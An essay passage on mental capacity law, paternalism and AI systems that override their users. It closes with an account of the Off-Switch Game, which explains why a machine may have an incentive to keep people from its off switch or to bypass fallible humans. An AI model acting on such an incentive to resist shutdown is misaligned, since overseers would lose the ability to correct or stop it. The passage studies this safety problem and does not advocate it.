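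The hospital also argued that Ms B was ambivalent, because she had felt some relief when the April preparations stopped and had agreed to consider rehabilitation. She explained that she was relieved to be spared the goodbyes. She had agreed to consider rehabilitation when her doctors didn't think she could decide for herself, and at that point she would "have tried anything". So the finding that she lacked capacity had helped to produce the agreement that the hospital later cited as a reason to doubt her capacity.

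Dr Sensky, a psychiatrist who gave evidence, thought that the clinicians had been wrong to look at Ms B's decision, which they couldn't endorse, before looking at her ability to make it. Ms B considered life on a ventilator worse than death and they didn't, a difference in values that more information wouldn't have removed. The judge agreed, warned of "a benevolent paternalism" towards severely disabled patients, and held that the hospital had been treating Ms B unlawfully since August. In guidance for later cases, the judge told doctors not to confuse a patient's capacity with the nature of her decision, however grave its consequences. Doctors who can't carry out a competent patient's wishes have to find others who will.

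Ms B understood the ventilator and had the authority to stop it, but she couldn't move her arms to switch it off. For seven months, her right depended on people who found it unbearable to do what she asked. When she won her case, the judge pointed out that she could now consider her choice freely and that her past decision to stop the ventilator didn't bind her.

### Whether riskier choices demand more capacity

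In *Re T*, an earlier case about a pregnant woman who refused a blood transfusion after a car crash, Lord Donaldson held that more serious decisions require greater capacity. Dr I, the other psychiatrist who gave evidence about Ms B, understood the law this way. Dr Sensky agreed only that such a serious decision called for the highest degree of scrutiny. Lord Donaldson's rule raises the standard the patient has to meet, while under Dr Sensky's approach the standard stays the same and other people check more carefully whether she meets it.

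The case for a higher standard rests on how much harm a mistake would do. If doctors wrongly conclude that a man has the capacity to refuse a flu vaccine, he may spend a week in bed, but if they make the same mistake about a ventilator, he dies.

But under a sliding standard, a man might have enough capacity to accept an amputation and too little to refuse it, although he would be considering the same operation and the same facts. His doctors could then override his refusal, and his consent would mean little if he wasn't free to withhold it. Defenders can reply that medical advice supports the amputation, so less can go wrong if he agrees to it and has misunderstood something. That is true, but the advice is a reason to expect a good result and has no bearing on how well he can think. The sliding standard makes the finding of capacity depend partly on the expected outcome, which the test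 is supposed to exclude.

Some decisions do require more ability because they are more complicated. Choosing between four courses of chemotherapy means keeping more in mind than deciding about a vaccine. But a dangerous decision is not necessarily a complicated one. Ms B's choice was as grave as a choice can be, yet it was not especially hard to understand.

When a mistake would do more harm, requiring stronger evidence of capacity is fairer than requiring greater capacity. A doctor who is 90 per cent sure that a patient has capacity can reasonably follow the patient's decision about a vaccine, but should get a second opinion before switching off a ventilator. Patients may not notice the difference between the two approaches, though, because a doctor who demands more evidence will also find fewer people capable. The judge in Ms B's case didn't have to choose between them. She quoted Lord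 Donaldson's rule, accepted Dr Sensky's assessment "unreservedly", and found that Ms B's competence was equal to the gravity of her decision.

### Who decides for a patient who can't

Roughly a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lack capacity when a key treatment decision has to be made, according to the studies cited in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*. In psychiatric wards the average is around 40 to 45 per cent.

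Some of these patients made an advance decision, which is a refusal of treatment made while they had capacity, in case they later lost it. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* observes that most people never make one, and that those who do often fail to foresee what eventually happens to them. Ms B wrote a living will in 1999, asking for treatment to be withdrawn if she could no longer give instructions and had a life-threatening condition. Her doctors told her that it wasn't specific enough to authorise switching off the ventilator.

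If a patient has left no usable advance decision, someone else has to choose. Under substituted judgement, a surrogate, usually a relative, tries to decide as the patient would have decided. Under a best-interests standard, the decision-maker chooses what is best for the patient overall. For example, an operation might prolong an unconscious man's life but leave him unable to speak. If he had often told his wife that he couldn't bear to lose his voice, substituted judgement would probably rule the operation out, while a best-interests decision that counted only his survival would favour it. English law uses the best-interests standard but requires the decision-maker to consider the patient's wishes and values, so the two standards will often lead to the same choice.

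*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* describes substituted judgement as a way of respecting the patient's former autonomy. That works only if surrogates know what patients want. In a 2006 systematic review, David Shalowitz and colleagues found that surrogates predicted patients' choices correctly about two-thirds of the time. Twenty years later, *Paediatric Preference Prediction* still presents errors on this scale as a challenge to substituted judgement.

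Discussing end-of-life care beforehand seems to help surrogates less than one would hope. *I Wish I Knew* (2025) summarises research in which such conversations didn't significantly improve surrogates' accuracy about what the patient wanted, and surrogates formally appointed by the patient were no more accurate than others. The conversations mainly made surrogates less likely to say they didn't know. That could be bad, because a wife who wrongly believes she knows what her husband wants has less reason to ask anyone else.

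### Predicting what a patient would have wanted

The error rate has led some researchers to propose that software make the prediction. The original proposal, a patient preference predictor, would infer a patient's wishes from the known preferences of people of similar age, sex and background. Critics objected that this threatens the patient's autonomy because it relies on what people like her want instead of on her own values. In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed a personalised predictor, or P4, which would be a language model trained further on material the patient had produced, such as her social media posts.

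*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) presented the first working predictor based on machine learning, which was closer to the original idea. The researchers used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. They built one model from demographic data, another from data that a hospital would probably have on file, and a third from richer information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best reached an accuracy of 70.6 per cent.

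That is a real improvement on asking a partner, but accuracy alone can make a predictor look better than it is. If 65 people in 100 wanted to be resuscitated, a program that predicted yes for everyone would be right 65 per cent of the time without using any information about them. Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, although letting someone die who wanted to be resuscitated is a different mistake from reviving someone who didn't.

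Language models have done about as well. Cheng, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, gave GPT-4, a model from 2023, some of a person's choices between treatments and had it predict others. It was right about 70 per cent of the time. In an experiment that varied the number of choices it was given, accuracy rose from 53 per cent with five to 64 per cent with ten, then levelled off. Newer models may do better. But the people in these tests were healthy and answered hypothetical questions, so the results show how accurately a model predicts questionnaire answers, which may differ from what the same people would want in intensive care.

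People's answers also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 participants tried a prototype AI agent meant to learn their wishes and speak for them later. Over five rounds of medical scenarios, nine of them revised at least one preference. Their views on lifestyle stayed stable, while their goals for care and the pain or cost they would accept shifted more. One participant said the scenarios revealed how "minute nuances" could change a choice. The exercise may have helped these people mostly by making them think, and they could have recorded the results in an advance decision without any predictor.

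*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* objects specifically to personalised predictors. Such a dilemma could arise from differences in how much patients write about their wishes. If a woman often wrote about how she wanted to die, her family can read what she wrote without a predictor. If she posted only photographs of her garden, a model trained on her posts has very little evidence of her wishes. Between these cases, a model might find a pattern across thousands of messages that no relative has time to read, but nobody can ask her whether the pattern is real.

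Other researchers have questioned what the predictors are for. *Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025) criticises a race towards ever more complex models and insists that the models be clinically relevant. Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, suggest using predictions to inform decisions about a patient's best interests. This seems the safer use, since a prediction that is wrong three times in ten would then be one piece of evidence, which the views of a relative or doctor could outweigh.

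No predictor, however accurate, can replace asking a patient who is able to answer. Suppose a predictor that was right 99 per cent of the time had predicted that Ms B wanted to stay on the ventilator. Her doctors would still have had to switch the ventilator off when she told them to, because she had a right to make the decision herself, not just to have someone guess it correctly.

### Whether anyone should decide for another adult

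Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and requires states to give them the support they may need to use it. Legal capacity is the standing to make decisions that the law recognises, while mental capacity is the ability to make them. The Mental Capacity Act lets a court disregard a decision when the person lacks mental capacity, but the UN committee that monitors the convention reads Article 12 as requiring states to replace substitute decision-making with support.

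One argument for the committee's reading is that tests of capacity are applied mainly to disabled people. A healthy man can cancel his pension without anyone asking a psychiatrist to assess him. Findings about capacity can also be easily overturned. For example, a psychiatrist reversed the finding about Ms B within a day.

No amount of support can help an unconscious patient to decide, which is an obvious difficulty for the committee's reading. Its supporters can answer that others should then act on the best interpretation of what she would want, which in her case is very close to substituted judgement. The main disagreement is about patients like LE, who was awake and objecting. On the committee's reading, her refusal should have carried the same legal force as anyone else's. The court's approach allowed surgeons to operate, however clearly she refused, because she couldn't make the decision.

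It's hard to accept that a refusal should always prevail when the person doesn't understand what she is refusing and may die as a result. But the committee's reading exposes a weakness in how the Act can work in practice. The Act requires doctors to support a person in deciding before they assess her capacity, but a hurried doctor may go straight to the assessment. Both sides would want that doctor to spend longer helping the patient decide.

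### Applying the capacity test to people who use AI

Suppose a pension company's AI invests better than almost all its customers do. The company wants to remove the button that lets customers overrule the AI, and argues that they aren't competent to use it. If the company had to prove this about one customer by the standards of the Mental Capacity Act, it would have trouble at every step.

Its evidence is only about picking investments and doesn't show whether she can decide how much risk to take, whether to hold shares in tobacco companies, or whether to let an AI manage her money at all. Meta-autonomy protects the last of these decisions, and someone who is very bad at picking shares can still be fully able to make it.

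The company would also have to prove that she in particular lacks capacity, because the law presumes that she has it. Figures showing that most customers lose money by overruling the AI wouldn't be enough. Dr Sensky similarly warned the court against assuming that a patient's capacity had diminished just because this could happen to people in her position.

Under the duty to help, the company also couldn't treat customers as unable to decide until it had tried to help them do so. If they press the button in a panic whenever the market falls, for example, it could show them how people who sold during earlier falls fared, or offer them a day to reconsider.

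Finally, losing money would show only that her decision turned out badly, not that she lacked the capacity to make it. An adult who understands the stop button in a self-driving car has the capacity to decide to press it even if stopping makes her late, while a toddler who presses it lacks that capacity even if he happens to prevent a crash. The test that the Court of Appeal adopted after *Re C* also requires an impairment or disturbance of mental functioning before someone can be found to lack capacity, and being worse than a machine at investing isn't one. If it were, people could lose capacity because AI improved, even though their own minds hadn't changed.

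So a machine's better judgement doesn't show that its user lacks capacity. The company may have other grounds for removing the button, and it may not need any, because the comparison with medicine is weaker here. Ms B's claim was for trespass to her person. English law starts from the principle that every person's body is inviolate, and the hospital was pumping air into hers without her consent. Nobody has a comparable right to a particular button on a financial product. Ms B's case strongly supports a person who wants to stop a machine that acts on her own body, such as a pacemaker or an insulin pump. It gives much less support to someone who wants to stop a machine that manages her savings, and less still to the woman in the taxi, who would also be stopping it for the man beside her.

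Medicine and AI both involve willing and unwilling people, so the comparison also fails as Floridi and colleagues first drew it, between the unwilling patient and the willing user. A patient who agrees to a general anaesthetic delegates decisions to the surgeon for several hours. She is a far better match for the driver using her map app than an unconscious man in an ambulance is. The loan applicant loses control involuntarily but keeps her full capacity. Her position is like that of Ms B between August and March, when everyone accepted that she could decide but somebody else's decision prevailed.

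The two cases also differ in who takes over the decision. A surrogate has a duty to follow the patient's values or act in her interests. A company that designs a machine to overrule its users may owe more to its shareholders. Even if a user did lack capacity, it wouldn't follow that the company was the right one to decide in the user's place.

### Whether dependence can come to resemble incapacity

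Ms B depended completely on a machine, and the judge still found her competent to make all the relevant decisions about her treatment, so physical dependence alone isn't incapacity. Losing a skill isn't either: a doctor who now misses adenomas without AI may need more training before she works alone, but she can still understand and weigh the reasons for using it.

Relying on a machine to help with the decision itself is less clear-cut. The Act's duty to support people suggests that this can be harmless or even good. If someone can follow a doctor's explanation only after a chatbot has put it into plain language, the chatbot is one of the practicable steps that help her to decide, and the decision is hers. But a user may stop using the machine to weigh her reasons and start asking it what to choose. If she then can't say what she wants without it, she is losing the third of the four abilities.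 Some of the people in Sharma and colleagues' study who let a chatbot write their romantic messages may have been starting to lose it. However, someone who would manage perfectly well without the service for a week has formed a habit rather than lost an ability, and conversations with a chatbot can't show which has happened.

For many of these users, *Re T* offers a closer medical comparison than incapacity does. The patient's mother had pressed her to refuse the transfusion. According to University Hospital Southampton's summary of the ruling, a refusal isn't effective if misinformation has diminished the patient's capacity to decide or another person's influence has overborne her will. Either can happen to a mentally healthy adult. It might also happen to a user who cuts off contact with her sister after a chatbot has spent months agreeing that the sister is plotting against her. Interfering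 with her choice on this ground would be soft paternalism, which leaves informed and voluntary choices alone. Whoever interfered would have to show that the chatbot had misled or overpowered her, and couldn't interfere just because they thought her choice was foolish.

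## Grounds for overriding a person's decision

A friend overrides the chatbot user's decision if he changes her password so that she can't open the chatbot, but not if he only urges her to phone her sister. If he overrides her decision, he owes her a reason. Philosophers have mostly argued about four reasons: that her choice harms somebody else, that she doesn't know or control what she is doing, that she agreed to the interference beforehand, and that the interference will do her good.

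### Harm to other people

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave the classic answer that society may force an adult to do something, or stop her from doing it, only to prevent harm to others. Her own good is a reason to argue or plead with her, but not to compel her.

Mill called his harm principle "one very simple principle." In his 1972 essay *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin objected that it is neither one nor simple. It combines two claims, that preventing harm to others sometimes justifies force and that a person's own good never does. Dworkin assumed that only extreme pacifists and anarchists would dispute the first claim, so he spent the essay on the second.

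Mill warned that harm doesn't always justify interference. Anyone who gets a job in an overcrowded profession does so at the expense of the other applicants, and society steps in only if they used fraud, treachery or force. In the taxi, the woman harms the man if she makes him late for hospital, and he exposes her to danger if he stops her from pressing the button. Mill's principle allows others to settle the dispute, but it doesn't determine who should win.

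Mill thought force was justified only by definite damage to others, or a definite risk of it. This was his reply to the objection that almost everything a person does affects somebody. If a gambler loses the wages his children depend on, Mill said, society may punish him for failing to support them, but he would deserve the same punishment if he had put the money into a sensible investment. Mill also thought a policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty, though nobody should be punished simply for being drunk.

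Risk is still a problem for this answer. Suppose driverless cars became so safe that human drivers were ten times as likely as they were to kill a pedestrian. Everyone who still drove would impose a small extra risk on people who hadn't agreed to it. Mill's principle could then support a ban on human driving, even though hardly any of the drivers it stopped would ever have hurt anyone.

### Whether stopping a wrong violates autonomy

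Mill treats force as a cost that preventing harm can justify. Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, argues that stopping unethical behaviour need not cost any autonomy at all. His argument, which draws on Kant, runs as follows:

1. To act is to behave for reasons, and autonomy is the ability to do so.
2. If a reason justifies an action for one person, it justifies the same action for everyone who has that reason.
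3. Someone who lies because it is convenient can't accept this. If everyone lied for convenience, nobody would believe the lies, and lying would be pointless.
4. Her reasons therefore contradict themselves, so her lie isn't a genuine action.
5. Whoever stops her interferes with her behaviour, but not with her autonomy.

Hooker adds that the coercion must be minimal, meaning it prevents only the unethical behaviour. A bystander may grab a mugger's arm, but may not tie up and gag a man who is about to falsify his tax return, because that would also prevent him from doing innocent things. Hooker allows some excess, which he calls overkill, if the person has implicitly consented to it. A burglar who would tie up anyone he found wrecking his own house can't complain that a homeowner violated his autonomy by tying him up.

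Hooker also applies these rules to machines. If a household robot could give coherent reasons for what it did, its owner couldn't ethically throw it away just because she wanted a newer one. She could still power it down for repair, because a fully autonomous robot would consent to that. Hooker's view would restrict the use of an off switch far more than Laitinen and Sahlgren's, since they see no present duty to respect a machine's self-government. But his standard may be too easy to meet. A chatbot can produce a plausible reason for almost any output, so the reason it gives is weak evidence that it acted on that reason.

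Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, put Hooker's test for respecting autonomy into logical notation. They treat each person's plan as a conditional: if certain conditions C hold, do A. My plan is consistent with yours when

◇P(A₁ ∧ A₂) ∨ ¬□P(C₁ ∧ C₂)

Either I can rationally believe that our actions could happen together, or I am not rationally required to believe that the conditions for both plans could hold at once.

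The test also covers people who are making a mistake. In an example from both papers, a man starts to cross the road to a bus stop, and a woman drags him back from a car he hasn't noticed. He can't both cross and be held back, so the left half of the formula is false. But he planned to cross only if no car was coming, and she planned to stop him only if one was. Those conditions can't both hold, so the right half is true, and she has used force without violating his autonomy.

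This works only if she has described his plan correctly. Kim and colleagues concede that whether coercion violates autonomy can depend on how one formulates the plans. A pension company could claim that its customer planned to sell her shares only if selling was wise, and then refuse to sell them because it wasn't. Ruling this out requires conditions that the customer would recognise as her own.

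A larger problem is that the account treats too many plans as unethical. Kim and colleagues count a plan as unethical if its maker can't rationally believe that it does at least as much good overall as the other ethical options. Someone who spends £3,000 on a holiday can hardly believe that no other use of the money would do more good. Her plan would then be unethical, and cancelling her booking wouldn't violate her autonomy. Hooker can reply that the coercion might be wrong for some other reason. Even so, a principle that protects only ethical choices doesn't protect much, and it gives a great deal of power to whoever judges what is ethical. Mill's version is safer because anyone who wants to override her choice has to show that it would harm someone else.

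### Choices that are uninformed or involuntary

Mill argued that if someone is about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe, and there's no time to warn him, anyone may seize him and turn him back. In Mill's view, this doesn't really infringe the man's liberty, because liberty means doing what one desires, and he "does not desire to fall into the river".

Mill added that if the bridge is merely dangerous, only the man can judge whether crossing is worth the risk, so others may warn him but not hold him back. He made exceptions for children, delirious people, and people too excited or absorbed to think properly.

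Soft paternalists generalise from this. Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a man whom nobody can warn about the bridge because he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would hold him back just long enough to find out whether he knows it is dangerous. If he does know and wants to die, the soft paternalist has to let him cross.

Joel Feinberg, the philosopher most closely associated with soft paternalism, judged whether to override a person's decision by how voluntary it was. According to Richard Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* (2005), Feinberg thought that preventing less than substantially voluntary self-harm was always a good reason for a criminal prohibition, but he rejected prohibitions whose only purpose was to protect people from their substantially voluntary choices.

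Another of Dworkin's examples shows how hard this can be to accept. A man is about to jump out of a window because he believes he will float to the ground. Someone who thinks only factual mistakes justify intervention may restrain him. Another man is about to jump because he thinks it important to be spontaneous. His mistake, if it is one, is about values, so restraining him would need a different justification. Most people would restrain both men, and would probably tell themselves that the second could not be thinking clearly. That may be true, but they need evidence other than the jump itself.

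The best objection to this ground is that no choice is perfectly informed or free from pressure, so anyone who wants to interfere can find something wrong with it. An exception for people who supposedly can't judge for themselves can grow very large. Mill himself excluded what he called barbarians from his principle and thought that a despot could rule them for their own improvement.

Feinberg's word "substantially" helps because it requires a serious defect in the choice. A time limit on the interference helps more. If someone interferes because a person doesn't know a fact, the justification ends once she has learned and understood it. If she was too upset to think, it ends when she calms down. Soft paternalism becomes hard paternalism if someone keeps holding a man back from an unsafe bridge after he understands the danger.

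### A person's own earlier consent

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. When he does beg, they tighten the ropes.

A psychiatric version of this arrangement is called a Ulysses contract or self-binding directive. A woman with bipolar disorder might write, while she is well, that her doctors should admit and treat her at the first signs of mania, even if she objects. She has lost a job and most of her savings in earlier episodes, and she knows that she sounds convincing in the first week of an episode. Unlike an advance decision, which refuses treatment, her directive requests it.

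The argument for honouring the directive is that her doctors would be carrying out her decision rather than substituting their own. She knows her illness, thought about the directive calmly, and foresaw the refusal they now face.

Floridi and colleagues rely on a gentler form of the same idea. A nudge changes how options appear to people without removing any of them or making them much more expensive. Floridi and colleagues claim that only "self-nudging", in which people arrange such influences for themselves, preserves autonomy. Their examples include a dieter who decides not to buy chocolate and someone who sets an alarm clock. This claim seems too strong, since the Stanford Encyclopedia reports that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein counts warnings and GPS directions as nudges, and a driver whose GPS suggests a turning hasn't lost any autonomy. The dieter can also go back to the shop, and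 the sleeper can turn off the alarm. Ulysses made sure that he couldn't act on a change of mind, so his crew need a stronger justification for holding him to his decision than people need for using a self-nudge.

When a woman has signed a directive asking to be treated even if she later refuses, it is hard to say whether her earlier or later decision has authority. If she lacks capacity when she refuses, her doctors may be able to treat her without the directive, which then serves mainly as evidence of what she would want. The case is harder if she still has capacity, because two decisions by the same competent person then conflict. Normally the later decision takes precedence, as it does when someone rewrites her will.

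Her doctors can't assume that her earlier, calmer self is always right. That self sees the illness more clearly, but her later self would be on the locked ward and may have learned something since, perhaps that a new drug works or that she would rather risk an episode than go back to that hospital.

Mill's argument about slavery offers a way to limit such contracts. He held that nobody should be able to sell himself into slavery, because the reason for respecting people's choices is their liberty, and a person who sells himself gives up all future use of it. A voluntary choice is also evidence that a person finds a situation at least bearable, but his staying is no longer evidence of that once he can't leave. Mill thought this reasoning applied far beyond slavery. He doubted that any agreements, except those about money, should leave people with no freedom at all to withdraw.

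The case for letting a person's earlier decision override a later one is strongest when she foresaw this kind of refusal, the signs she described have appeared, and the arrangement ends on its own. A directive that allows two weeks of treatment meets the last condition, unlike one that lets doctors detain her until they are satisfied.

### A competent person's own good

Hard paternalists would sometimes override a choice that is informed and voluntary and that the person never agreed to give up. In the Stanford Encyclopedia, Dworkin suggests that X acts paternalistically towards Y when:

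- what X does, or fails to do, interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy
- Y hasn't consented
- X does it only because X believes it will improve Y's welfare, or otherwise promote Y's interests, values or good

The third condition excludes a lot of what companies do. If the pension company removes its override button because it fears lawsuits, it isn't acting paternalistically, even if its press release mentions the customers' welfare. It can't defend the decision by arguing that it was good for customers, because that wasn't why it removed the button.

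Beauchamp and Childress, in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, accept hard paternalism in medicine under strict conditions. The patient must face a significant, preventable harm, and the interference must be likely to prevent it. The expected benefit to the patient must outweigh the risk to them. There must be no reasonable alternative to limiting the patient's autonomy, and the doctor must choose the least restrictive means that would work. A nurse might meet all these conditions if she raised the bed rails of a man who had just taken a sedative and insisted that he wouldn't fall out. Amputating C's leg against his will would have failed them, because a milder treatment was available and worked.

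The legal scholar Thaddeus Pope notes that Beauchamp and Childress defend only individual acts of hard paternalism, not policies. Their defence could cover a nurse who overrides one patient's decision, but not a company that builds an override into a million devices, because the company has adopted a policy for people it has never met.

In *On Distinguishing Justifiable from Unjustifiable Paternalism*, Kopelman (2004) takes the stricter view that doctors may override a patient only if the patient lacks competence or threatens others. She discusses Dax Cowart, who suffered second- and third-degree burns over 67 per cent of his body in a gas explosion. Doctors treated him for months while he demanded that they stop. He survived, became a lawyer, and still maintained that they should have let him refuse treatment.

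Cowart's case separates two objections to paternalism that Arneson (1998) also distinguishes in *Paternalism*. The practical objection is that, in the long run, allowing paternalism does more harm than good, or less good than a strict ban would. The other is that paternalism violates a right of autonomy even if it turns out well.

Mill's practical objection to interference was that even an ordinary person knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. Outsiders have to rely on general assumptions, which may be wrong or may not fit her. But an editor's summary of Dworkin's essay explains that a utilitarian argument like this can establish only a presumption against interference. That presumption no longer holds if outsiders sometimes know better and can tell when they do.

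Behavioural economists have found many cases where people do badly by their own standards. People are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90 per cent of patients survive it than if they hear that 10 per cent die. Employees who want to save for retirement often don't enrol in a pension scheme, and savings rates rise when employers enrol them automatically and let them opt out. These findings cast doubt on whether people know the best way to achieve their goals, but much less doubt on whether they know what their goals are.

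The findings also don't show that force is necessary. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler concluded that employers and governments should nudge people towards goals they already have, and leave every option open. Critics object that many nudges work without people noticing them, or take advantage of bad reasoning. But nudges may not need to be hidden: the Stanford Encyclopedia describes a study of end-of-life care in which a default choice worked just as well after researchers had told people about it. If an open nudge is enough, coercion fails Beauchamp and Childress's test of the least restrictive means.

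The philosopher Sarah Conly rejects the objection that overriding people's decisions disrespects them as rational agents. She argues that people are much less rational than this assumes, and that treating them as they are isn't disrespectful. She would let the state compel people where this serves goals they already have, and would ban cigarettes on these grounds.

Her argument is strongest for something like seat belts, where the interference is tiny, the harm is enormous, and almost everyone wants to avoid it. It is weaker for Cowart, who thought survival wasn't worth the pain of the treatment and hadn't made a mistake in reasoning about how to reach his goals. Officials and companies are also prone to the errors Conly describes, and they often have interests of their own. Her argument also doesn't remove one of the standard objections Pope lists, which is that people develop by making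 choices. A machine that prevents all of someone's mistakes with money may leave that person no better at managing it.

### Seven questions about an override

These arguments suggest what anyone who wants to override a person's decision should be able to answer.

1. **Whose interests are at stake?** If the decision affects only the person who made it, preventing harm to others can't justify the override.
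2. **Can the person decide, and does she know what she is deciding?** If not, others may have grounds to delay her, inform her, or decide for her until she can.
3. **How grave is the harm, and can anyone undo it?** The harm of overriding her belongs in the comparison too.
4. **Would the intervention work?** Force that only postpones the harm, or moves it elsewhere, has little to recommend it.
5. **Would something milder do?** Mill's example was poison. A warning label doesn't restrict anyone who wants to buy it, whereas requiring a doctor's certificate makes it expensive for everyone and impossible for some.
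6. **Who has the authority to intervene?** Anyone may pull a man off a collapsing bridge. With more time, the person's earlier instructions, the law or a court should settle who may act.
7. **How does the override end, and who reviews it?** It should stop when the reason for it does, and somebody other than the person who imposed it should be able to check.

A good answer to one question doesn't always make up for a bad answer to another. For example, a company with no authority over a customer's decision doesn't gain any by showing that its intervention would work.

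### The spending lock

Nadia has an AI assistant that can buy things for her. In January, after a month of late-night shopping, she tells it to refuse any purchase over £200. One afternoon in March, she orders it to remove the limit so that she can buy a £900 bicycle. She is sober, she can afford it, and the money is hers. In January she didn't say what the assistant should do if she changed her mind.

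The assistant should remove the lock because only Nadia's interests are at stake, she is capable of deciding, and she can sell the bicycle if she never rides it. The assistant may remind her once why she set the lock. If it does more than that, the company that designed the assistant is overriding her without good grounds.

Now suppose that in January she also told the assistant to wait 24 hours before obeying any order to remove the lock. This changes the answer, and the lock stays on until Wednesday afternoon, because she foresaw that she would want it off and chose how long to make herself wait. The override carries out her own instruction and ends without anyone's permission, so she can buy the bicycle on Wednesday if she still wants it.

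If she had asked for a permanent lock, the company should not have enforced it. She would have given up all later control over her own spending, much as Mill's slave gives up his liberty, though the loss would have been far smaller. The company could reasonably have treated her request as one for the longest delay it offers, perhaps a month.

A woman who sets a 24-hour delay on her spending to stop herself shopping at night may one day need £400 for a flight that evening because her father is dying. The delay shouldn't hold in that case. Nobody could sensibly think she meant it to cover this, and by waiting a day she could lose her last chance to see him. Even a delay she chose herself therefore needs an exception for emergencies, or someone she can reach who has the power to lift it.

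Suppose instead that there is no delay, but a caller posing as her bank has persuaded her to move £900 into a "safe" account. If the assistant has good evidence of the fraud, it should hold the payment and tell her why. She is in the same position as the man at the bridge, since she doesn't want to pay a thief, and she may never recover the money. If the caller is actually her brother and she knows she is lending him £900, the assistant should let the payment go through.

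Her husband's say in removing the lock depends on whose money it is. If they share the account and set the lock together, they must both agree to remove it, because half of the money at risk is his. If the account is hers alone, but he agreed to a more expensive flat because he was counting on the lock, she owes him some consideration. Mill thought that someone who encourages others to rely on her takes on moral obligations to them, which she can't ignore even though other considerations may outweigh them. She therefore has good reason to talk to her husband first, but he isn't entitled to keep her account locked.

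Suppose the company finds that 80 per cent of customers who remove a spending lock regret it within a month. This doesn't change how the company should treat Nadia's order in March, because the figure doesn't show that she misunderstands anything, and she may be one of the other 20 per cent. But it is a good reason for the company to offer every customer a 24-hour delay when they first set a lock, and to tell them why.

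In the last variation, she gives the order at three in the morning. She has tried to buy eleven things in an hour, and she has written that she is about to become famous and needs a wardrobe to match. The assistant can justifiably hold the orders until later that morning and offer to contact someone she has named. The hold does her little harm, because she can buy everything then if she still wants it. But the assistant sees only her orders and messages, and it can't tell mania from high spirits with much confidence. If nineteen out of twenty nights like this one are harmless, the assistant delays nineteen sound decisions for every bad one it catches. That may be acceptable if the hold lasts six hours, but it would be much harder to defend if the hold lasted a month.

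## A formal model of when a machine should defer to the person at the switch

Nadia's assistant had to choose between carrying out her orders and holding them, without knowing for certain what she wanted or how clearly she was thinking. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) built a small mathematical model of this kind of choice to study a safety problem. A machine can't achieve its goal once someone has switched it off, so it may have a reason to keep people away from the switch, even if nobody programmed it to protect itself. They looked for conditions under which it would have a reason to leave the switch alone.

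### The off-switch game

The game has two players, a human and a robot, which can be any AI system. The robot's only goal is to do what is best for the human by her own standards. She knows her standards but can't write them all down, so the robot has to guess some of them.

Suppose Nadia's assistant finds a cheap, non-refundable flight for a trip she has mentioned. It has three options:

- **Act:** it books the flight without giving her a chance to stop it.
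- **Wait:** it tells her what it plans to do, and she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.
- **Switch itself off:** it books nothing.

Let U be the value of the booking to Nadia, which is negative if the booking would leave her worse off. Booking nothing is worth 0.

| The robot's choice | Worth, if she would stop it | Worth, if she would let it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Act | U | U |
| Wait | 0 | U |
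| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

If the assistant acts at once, the result is worth U whether or not Nadia would have stopped it, and being bypassed does not in itself count as a harm to her.

The robot's incentive to wait, written Δ (delta), is the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of its best alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

E stands for expected value, an average weighted by the robot's probabilities. π(U) is the probability that the human lets the robot go ahead when the action is worth U. If Δ is positive, the robot does better by waiting.

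### When the person never makes a mistake

Say the flight is worth +10 with probability 0.8, because the dates probably suit Nadia, and −20 with probability 0.2. Booking it without asking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the assistant waits and Nadia always decides correctly, she accepts the good flight and refuses the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 and Δ is 8 − 4 = 4.

Theorem 1 covers every case of this kind. It assumes that the human is rational, which here means that she stops the action whenever it would make her worse off and otherwise allows it. Then

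Δ = min( Pr(U > 0) · E[U | U > 0], Pr(U < 0) · E[−U | U < 0] )

The first quantity in the brackets is the benefit she would miss if the robot switched itself off, and the second is what she would lose if it acted without asking. For the flight they are 8 and 4, so the smaller is 4. Neither can be negative, so the robot never gains by bypassing a rational human. If the robot thinks the action could be good or bad, waiting is strictly better.

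This result depends on the robot treating her decision as information about U. Suppose lightning might cut the power while the robot waits. Lightning is as likely to prevent a good booking as a bad one, so the robot can't do better by waiting than by choosing the better of its other two options.

A robot that is certain of U can't learn anything from her either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that such a robot has no reason to bypass a rational human but does better by bypassing anyone who might make a mistake.

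### When the person sometimes makes mistakes

Nadia might misread the dates, so let e be the probability that she makes the wrong decision. She accepts the good flight with probability 1 − e, which contributes 8(1 − e), and wrongly accepts the bad one with probability e, which contributes −4e. Waiting is now worth 8 − 12e. That is more than 4 when e is below one third, and in that case the assistant should ask her.

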